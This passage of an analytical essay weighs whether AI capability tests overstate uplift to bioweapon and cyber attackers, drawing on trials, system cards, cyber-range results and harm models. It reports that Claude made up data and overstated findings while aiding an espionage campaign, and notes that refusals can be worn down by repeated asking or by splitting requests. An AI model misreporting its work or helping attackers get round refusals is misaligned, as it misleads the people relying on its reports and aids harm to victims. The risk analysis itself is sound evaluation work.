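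The 41% is best read as an upper estimate for the hands-on step, because people who worked out a correct plan may also have been more careful at the bench than those who didn't. If all 31 people who chose wrongly would have failed even with a correct plan, the rate for the whole group would be 20%. However, people who spent weeks on the wrong pieces had less time to practice with the right ones, so good advice from the start might have improved their bench work.

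These figures also cover only the people who had AI. The bad advice helps explain why having a chatbot helped them so little, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without one, because the internet group did about as well on this task.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they cope much better with badly written prompts. The second improvement could especially help novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. The researchers therefore think a new trial could find greater uplift. I think that's likely, but the accuracy of a model's advice is a kind of benchmark score, and in the medical study, chatbots that were nearly always right on their own did not help the people using them.

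### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

SecureBio had already attacked the first explanation in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for several different things. It can mean physical skill, expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or know-how spread across a team. They think it's more useful to ask how long each skill takes to acquire:

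| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these is a real barrier for novices. But they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than many people assume. Their whole case depends on this claim, which is hard to check in public because a detailed defense of it would be dangerous to publish.

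They support the rest with their combined experience of about 60 years in the laboratory and with the large number of people who learn these skills. US universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most students have teachers, working equipment and someone to ask when an experiment fails, all of which a person working in secret may lack.

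The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher, and its results fit the table fairly well. Within eight weeks, most participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid and grow cells, but few managed the harder core tasks.

The historical case for the barrier depends on how knowledge is shared as well as on manual skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past state and terrorist programs, partly by interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The programs were slow and expensive, and they rarely achieved what their sponsors wanted. She argues that this was because the crucial knowledge belonged to people and to teams that had worked together, and was hard to transfer to anyone else. Secrecy made this worse by stopping scientists from sharing what they had learned. If governments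 with money, trained staff and written procedures had this much trouble, a lone novice with a chatbot should have more.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to turn novices into a weapons program. It is weaker against Jia and colleagues' narrower worry, since governments wanted weapons they could produce and store in quantity. Unlike a file of written procedures, a model can also answer follow-up questions, and a secretive group can consult one without recruiting anybody. None of the programs in the book had such a tool, so we can't learn from their history how much difference it would have made.

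The two sides are partly talking about different skills. SecureBio's case is strongest for the skills in the top rows of the table, where practice is enough, and the historical case for those in the bottom rows, where a novice would need an expert's judgment. How much more newer models would help novices therefore depends largely on whether they can supply that judgment.

### Judgment in newer models

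Newer models are improving, but judgment is still among their weaker points. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the moment of a decision and asked them what to do next. For each task, reviewers had broken the laboratory's actual decision into 20 to 22 criteria. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of them. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

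The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and it treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, though another choice might also have worked. One-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, so a user who knows which hint to give could get much more from the same model than a user who doesn't.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, shows a similar pattern. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at judging which approach an expert would consider best. OpenAI found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. Two pandemic scientists who tested a version without safeguards, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), said it struggled to combine known ideas into anything new. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist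 knowledge, so they didn't test what the model could do for a specialist.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. Researchers think these difficult tasks are relevant to real risks, but this is still a theory.

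Test designers are also trying to get closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw data, because images chosen for scientific papers tend to be clearer than what a researcher sees at the bench. But even a realistic test like this measures the model alone, as does *BenchBench-Cloning*. The latter's designers add that a single question and answer poorly reflects how scientists use AI, since in practice a model could ask what materials are available or revise its plan after a failure. Scores from single-question tests would therefore tend to be too low.

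### Trials with trained biologists

The best evidence on skilled users comes from system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

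| Who wrote the plan | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had six people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Comparisons between models are even less certain. Plans written with Opus 4.6 had more failures on average than those written with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group did its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three, and with ten people per group, a few weak plans can change the average a lot.

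On average, Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a trained biologist, although the biologists' best plans had only two critical failures and the model's own runs had three to five. No plan was complete. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, but the actual average was more than twice that.

A plan with four fatal errors fails as surely as one with seven. Fewer errors help only if the user can find and fix those that remain. Suppose a plan has k fatal errors and the user has an independent chance q of catching each one. The chance of ending up with a workable plan is:

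P = qᵏ

| Chance of catching each error | Seven errors | Four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 66% |

Reducing the model's errors from seven to four gives the less skilled user about five more successes per hundred attempts and the more skilled user about 18 more, although the less skilled user's success rate rises by a much larger factor. Real errors are not independent, and a failed experiment may reveal some of them, but the calculation shows how the same improvement in advice can add more successes for someone who is already competent.

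In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that people should read AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements can support. Here, Anthropic measured only the quality of written plans. It says a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

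### Generalists and specialists

Later system cards examine whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan a defense against a crop disease. Three teams had a biologist who specialized in plant diseases, and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

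Assuming eight-hour days, that would be a 36-fold time saving, but nobody did the task without AI, so the time it would have taken is an expert estimate. Similar estimates were badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial. The comparison between generalists and specialists is more informative because both groups did the work. However, each group had only three teams, so chance could easily explain the ranking.

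In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better because they noticed small technical problems, including a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Both exercises suggest that AI can close much of the gap between a biologist in the right specialty and one in a neighboring field, but they don't show that it can do the same for a novice. The "generalists" had PhD-level training, and each had a partner who knew how to get good answers from the model. Most novices in the Active Site trial had neither advantage.

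Attempts to plan harm have gone less well. In the Mythos 5 tests, five teams that each included a PhD biologist produced plans for a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also asks experts to rate the help they get on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the help saves an expert meaningful time and 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The median rating was 2 for Mythos Preview and also 2 among biologists for Mythos 5.1. The scale is coarse and the panels are small, so these ratings could miss a moderate improvement.

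Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's estimate that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports written by teams using it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. On one task, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without AI, but as the 2025 programmers showed, users are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Mowshowitz agrees that this model did not cross Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but doubts that exercises of this kind will give warning before a model crosses it.

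### Who gains most?

Anthropic's experts have given apparently conflicting answers. Several of those who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported instead that the model was more capable when the user had more expertise. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

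These observations fit together if AI supplies missing knowledge but the user still has to supply much of the judgment. Novices have the most knowledge to gain but are the least able to spot the AI's mistakes, while leading specialists can spot them but already have most of the knowledge. The largest practical gain may therefore go to people in between, such as a trained biologist working outside their own specialty. Better models could shift the largest gain towards novices by making fewer mistakes or catching their own.

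Some skilled people with troubling projects use these models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". The report's wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended, and the blocks don't show how much Claude had helped them.

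No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI. Such a trial might need fewer people than the novice trial did, because experts would succeed more often. If half of them finished a task without AI and three-quarters finished with it, a one-sided test for a benefit at the 5% significance level would need about 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On the same basis, detecting a doubling of the success rate among Active Site's novices would take about 250 per group.

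Recruiting 90 biologists for weeks of laboratory work would still be hard. Righetti, writing for METR, thinks the main shortage is people who can organize such trials, not money, and expects future trials to be quicker now that a team has learned how to run them. Anthropic said in its Mythos Preview card that it was supporting longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect the risk.

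## Does the gap appear in cyberattacks, where the work is digital?

Cyberattacks lack several of the obstacles that held back the novices in the Active Site laboratory. All the work happens on a computer, so nobody has to learn hands-on technique. An attacker usually finds out within minutes whether an attempt worked and can try again. AI agents can also work alone, without a user who leaves out important details or ignores good advice. If test scores still greatly overstate how much AI helps attackers, there must be another reason, such as the differences between test networks and real ones.

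### What cyber tests measure and where models stand

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other benchmarks give the model a known flaw in real software and test whether it can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The most realistic tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack.

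The AI Security Institute, a UK government research organization, is running out of challenges that leading models can't solve. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute also has six longer tasks, each of which it estimates would take a human expert at least eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six every time, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

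Models took a little longer to complete the ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10.

The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which it describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

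Other tests are still far from saturated. The table compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with OpenAI's previous leading cyber model. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
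| ExploitBench (older known flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (flaws from June to August 2026) | 5.5% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | No runs completed | 11 of 12 runs completed |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware, and its results suggest that even a model with a perfect score on an older benchmark fails at much of the work on real products.

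OpenAI created the newer ExploitBench set because models might have learned about older flaws in training. Astra scored 61 points lower on it. The original test's credit for partial progress can't explain the drop, because Astra's perfect score there required full success on every flaw. Prior exposure may explain some of it, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. Sol's score also fell sharply, and Astra went from scoring 1.3 times as high as Sol to about seven times as high. The original test therefore overstated how well both models could exploit new flaws, and it made the difference between them look too small.

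### What the tests leave out

The AI Security Institute's two older ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. Thesis9 reports that Zero Energy had no security team watching either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing penalty could matter a great deal in a long attack. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching the attacker at each of 32 steps, the attacker reaches the end undetected 52% of the time. That falls to 19% if the chance at each step is 5%, and to 3% if it is 10%. A model that finishes such a range every time might therefore fail four times in five on a network with fairly modest monitoring. These figures assume that detection at each step is independent, which it isn't, but retries that carry no penalty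 in a test can end a real attack.

A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker with many possible targets. If each attempt costs $50 in computing and 1% succeed, each successful break-in costs $5,000 on average. The institute's results apply most directly to such attackers, because it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once it had access.

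Twelve successes on Zero Energy show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on twelve different networks.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. They mostly got in by basic means, so these incidents show only that the models can get into weakly protected systems.

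### Was Mythos Preview a real advance?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so capable that it first gave the model to selected organizations to secure their software, through Project Glasswing. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several benchmarks and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, considering the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

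Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and those two did perform similarly. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Anthropic also found a large improvement in its own tests on real software.

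The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a sharp rise in spending on the search can increase the number of flaws found even if the model is no better at finding them.

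Users reported mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But in curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence it was better than earlier tools. Those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

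Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and more accurately identified which flaws were serious. That could save people a lot of checking.

Since then, other models have overtaken Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 it scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index, compared with 171 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's safeguards, scored 160, about the same as the leading closed models six or seven months earlier.

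### Trials of people with and without AI

The best trial of how much AI helps attackers had a disappointing result that went out of date almost immediately. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, to work on security challenges with or without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

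The main outcome was whether people completed any of three simulated attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so even a large relative benefit would have been difficult to detect on them, as in the Active Site trial.

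AI helped novices most with the opening questions, perhaps because it taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences could also be due to chance. Refusals hindered half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

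The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer, using two models from early 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a program got stuck.

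| | Trial participants | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly from 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| How AI was used | As a chatbot | As an agent acting on the computer |
| Time | Up to 8 hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |

Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The researchers ran the agents themselves, and a novice might have had trouble installing the software or noticing that it was stuck. One model also benefited from progress that an earlier one had made on the same target. But starting an agent takes far less skill than following a chatbot's advice, so a small uplift from a chatbot is poor evidence about what an agent could do for the same person.

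Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a competition in which 73.3% of 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, whereas novices appeared to gain more in the randomized trial. Hack The Box did not report assigning teams to use AI at random, so the teams with agents may have been more skilled or more motivated.

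### Documented attacks

Real attacks show whether AI works against targets that nobody built for a test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

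Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions. In one example, Claude worked alone for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That assumes the AI's work was as good as theirs, but Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, as the programmers in METR's trial did. The case shows extensive automation, but it can't be used to measure uplift because nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations the group would have breached without AI.

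By the following summer, Anthropic was seeing many kinds of attackers work this way. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, CyberScoop notes. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic says individuals were running multi-victim campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

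These cases are good evidence that AI can do much of the work in a real attack, but they don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of attackers on Anthropic's platform, but the 832 banned accounts in the analysis were only those with enough detail to assess, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Anthropic also can't see attacks that use other companies' models or open-weight ones.

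### Why incident counts settle little

Estimates of how many attacks involve AI vary widely. IBM (2026) estimates that one in four malicious breaches do, while CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a much higher figure for ransomware, in which criminals demand payment to restore data or keep it private. The two figures cover different kinds of attack, and "AI-enabled" and "linked to AI" may mean different things. An attacker who used a chatbot to translate one message could count as using AI under a loose definition, even if the translation made no difference to the outcome.

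Growth figures have the same problem. The security company CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). But if attackers start using AI for work they already did, AI-enabled attacks can double without any increase in total attacks. CrowdStrike also sells protection against attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasize the threat.

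Data on losses don't isolate AI's effect either. IBM found that AI-enabled breaches cost victims an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. AI may have made the attacks more damaging, but better-funded attackers may also be more likely to use AI and to choose large victims. Two-thirds of ransomware victims in a survey believed AI had made the attack more effective, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. But victims rarely see how the attackers worked, so they can't easily judge AI's effect.

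Counts of attacks that used AI can also be too low. Many victims never report an attack, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could make it even harder to work out who was responsible, since one agent can build on access that another left behind.

Even a complete count of breaches would mix the effects of AI on attackers and defenders. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 20 breaches. If AI doubles the number of attempts and defenders use it to halve the success rate, there are still 20 breaches, but there would have been 40 without the defenders' use of AI.

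A gap like this may have appeared in mid-2026. Martin reported in September that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities from their tools. A benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a difficult flaw would miss much of that effect, because attacks on easy targets don't require the hardest skills.

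The incident record also lags behind the scores, since most of the attacks documented so far involved weaker models than those that now lead the cyber benchmarks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving its Fable or Mythos models through August 2026, though that may be due to safeguards and restricted access as much as to any limit on what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra came out only in September.

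## Does the lesson from productivity carry over to malicious use?

Premise 3 is the claim that whatever keeps AI from helping honest workers as much as its scores suggest will also keep it from helping attackers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known skeptics about AI's economic effects, don't rely on this claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect slow economic change because companies have to build products, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators before they benefit from a new ability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also published by the Institute, they point out that an attacker can skip this slow process. Their case for limited harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which productivity trials can't measure.

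Slow adoption also can't explain METR's 2025 result, because the programmers already had the tools. If anything from that trial carries over to malicious use, it is the difficulty of getting useful work out of the models. Some of the same difficulty appeared in the Active Site laboratory, where unreliable output misled novices, and in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, where the attackers had to check for made-up results. Premise 3 is therefore partly right, but honest and malicious work differ in ways that change how much these problems matter.

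### How the two cases compare

| Feature | METR's programmers | Malicious users | Malicious uplift, compared with the programmers' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | Experts on their own projects | Anyone from novices to specialists | Probably larger for novices |
| What AI can change | Time taken | Often whether they finish at all | Larger for people who would otherwise fail |
| Whose result matters | The average user's | The few most able or persistent | Larger, if AI helps those few |
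| Standard of work | Must satisfy reviewers | Needs to work once | Larger where failed attempts are cheap |
| Working conditions | Open | Secret | Could be larger or smaller |
| Other obstacles | Few | Intent, materials and defenses | Same uplift, but less harm |

Starting skill is probably the most important difference. The programmers could do all the work themselves and had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, so it could add little. A novice has much more to gain but is worse at spotting mistakes. The Active Site trial provides a little evidence on how these effects balance. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience with biology or AI affected how much AI helped novices grow cells. Participants with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed without AI, and the pattern with AI looked similar, so AI doesn't seem to have made up for differences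 in ability. But nearly all the participants were beginners, so the trial can't show how the benefit differs between beginners and experts.

The programming trial measured time, whereas an attacker may care more about succeeding at all. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) connects the two by treating the chance of success as something that depends on how long a person keeps trying. In simplified form, its estimate of the harm that AI adds is:

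added harm = a × D × E[p₁(T) − p₀(T)]

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, and T is the time a person invests. The chance of success after that much time is p₁ with AI and p₀ without it, and E means the average over everyone who tries.

Suppose a project takes 12 months of work, and each month there is a 10% chance that the person gives up or gets caught. About 28% of people will finish. If AI cuts the work to eight months, 43% will, so saving a third of the time raises the success rate by about half. If AI instead made the project take 19% longer, as it did for METR's programmers, only about 22% would finish. Changes in speed therefore matter more here than they do for a programmer who is certain to finish and would only gain or lose time.

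A small average effect can also hide a large effect on the few people who matter most to safety. Suppose AI does nothing for 990 people out of 1,000 but raises the other ten people's chance of success from 1% to 30%. The average success rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which no affordable trial could detect. A group of 77 people, the size of Active Site's AI group, would have a 46% chance of including none of the ten. Such people may not exist, and the most able may gain least because they need the least help, but we can't tell from a small average effect whether a few people gain a lot.

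Attackers can also ignore many of the standards that made AI's work less useful to the programmers. Most of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests in METR's 2025 comparison fell short only on things like documentation, which wouldn't matter to someone who needed the code to work once. This advantage is greatest in cyberattacks, where a failed attempt may set the attacker back very little. In laboratory work, one undetected error can waste weeks, and lowering standards won't make an experiment succeed.

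Secrecy could increase or reduce uplift. A programmer can ask a colleague for help, but someone planning an attack takes a risk by asking anyone. AI may be more useful to attackers because it replaces advice they can't safely get from a person. But attackers also have to hide their purpose from AI companies, which refuse some requests and ban users they catch. Attackers can switch to open-weight models, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusals can stop a determined attacker, because a harmful project may consist of requests that look innocent. For example, a persuasive email could be for marketing or for fraud, and the request often doesn't include enough information to distinguish the two.

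Overall, these differences give more reasons to think the 2025 programming result understates malicious uplift than overstates it. But they don't all apply to the same attacker. Novices have the most room to improve, while the people best able to exploit AI's advice usually already have some training.

### From uplift to expected harm

Intent, materials and defenses affect how much harm follows from a given uplift. A simple way to include them is:

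expected harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of people who try in a year, A is the number of attempts each person makes, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. A laboratory trial measures part of what determines P and gives almost no information about the other three terms.

The following numbers are invented. In each case, AI makes an attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else.

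| | Common fraud | Rare small attack | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Attempts each | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $1 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm per year without AI | $100 million | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Harm added by AI | $50 million | $50,000 | $500 million |

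The same modest uplift adds ten thousand times as much expected harm for the catastrophe as for the small attack. But only one person a decade attempts the catastrophe, and AI raises the annual chance that it succeeds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 667. Nobody could detect that change in a record of past attacks. For the common fraud, successes would rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and investigators would soon notice.

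Someone who misread a test score as evidence of a fivefold uplift would expect AI to add $4 billion a year in harm in the catastrophe case. The true figure is $500 million, which is an eighth as much but still a lot of harm.

Changes in the other terms can outweigh the uplift or add to it. If defenders used AI to halve the chance of success, harm would fall to 0.75 times its original level despite the 1.5-fold uplift. If all four terms rose 1.5 times, harm would increase about fivefold.

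Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this breakdown for nine kinds of cyberattack. They define two kinds of uplift that together cover the first three terms:

efficacy uplift = P with AI / P without AI

volume uplift = (N × A with AI) / (N × A without AI)

They also looked for "target uplift", in which attackers move on to larger or better-defended victims, but found no clear pattern.

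Because the terms are multiplied together, the researchers used logarithms to calculate each term's share of an increase in harm. If AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, harm triples. The logarithm of 2 is 63% of the logarithm of 3, so the extra attackers account for 63% of the increase and the higher success rate for 37%.

In seven of the nine cases, the leading models of late 2025 increased expected losses. No single term explained most of the increase across the cases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A trial that measured only the chance of success would therefore have missed much of the estimated effect.

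The estimated risk from the most capable spies fell, on the grounds that AI tools might mislead and hinder them. This resembles what happened to METR's programmers, but it is not evidence that AI slows elite attackers. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the role of experts, and part of the decrease came from how those models expressed uncertainty. For one kind of ransomware attack, nine human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the language models did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

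The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Even so, the disagreement suggests that experts know least about the quantities that capability tests can't measure.

### Could AI change how many people try?

The calculation in the *Example Safety Case* assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but people are more likely to try something when they think they can do it.

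How much this matters for biology depends on why attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their rarity mostly to technical difficulty and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, AI that made the work easier could increase both the number of people who try and their chance of success. If attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to commit one, easier methods would add few attempts. The small number of past attacks fits both explanations.

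People have predicted a rise in attempts before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) challenged the idea that hobbyist biology would put dangerous tools in the hands of terrorists. One 2008 article it discusses described a future in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. Such predictions are a reason to be cautious about claims that a technology will remove the barriers to an attack. They are weaker evidence about AI because, unlike cheaper equipment, it can answer a beginner's questions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

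People decide whether to attempt an attack based on what they believe AI can do. The programmers in METR's study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and a would-be attacker could make the same mistake. Suppose AI makes each attempt only 0.79 times as likely to succeed, which was the raw result for Active Site's core tasks, but its reputation leads twice as many people to try. If the newcomers are as capable as the others, the number of successes rises by 58%. The newcomers would probably be less capable, and many might get caught. Even so, a model that gives no real uplift could increase harm by encouraging more people to try.

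### An estimate for lone attackers

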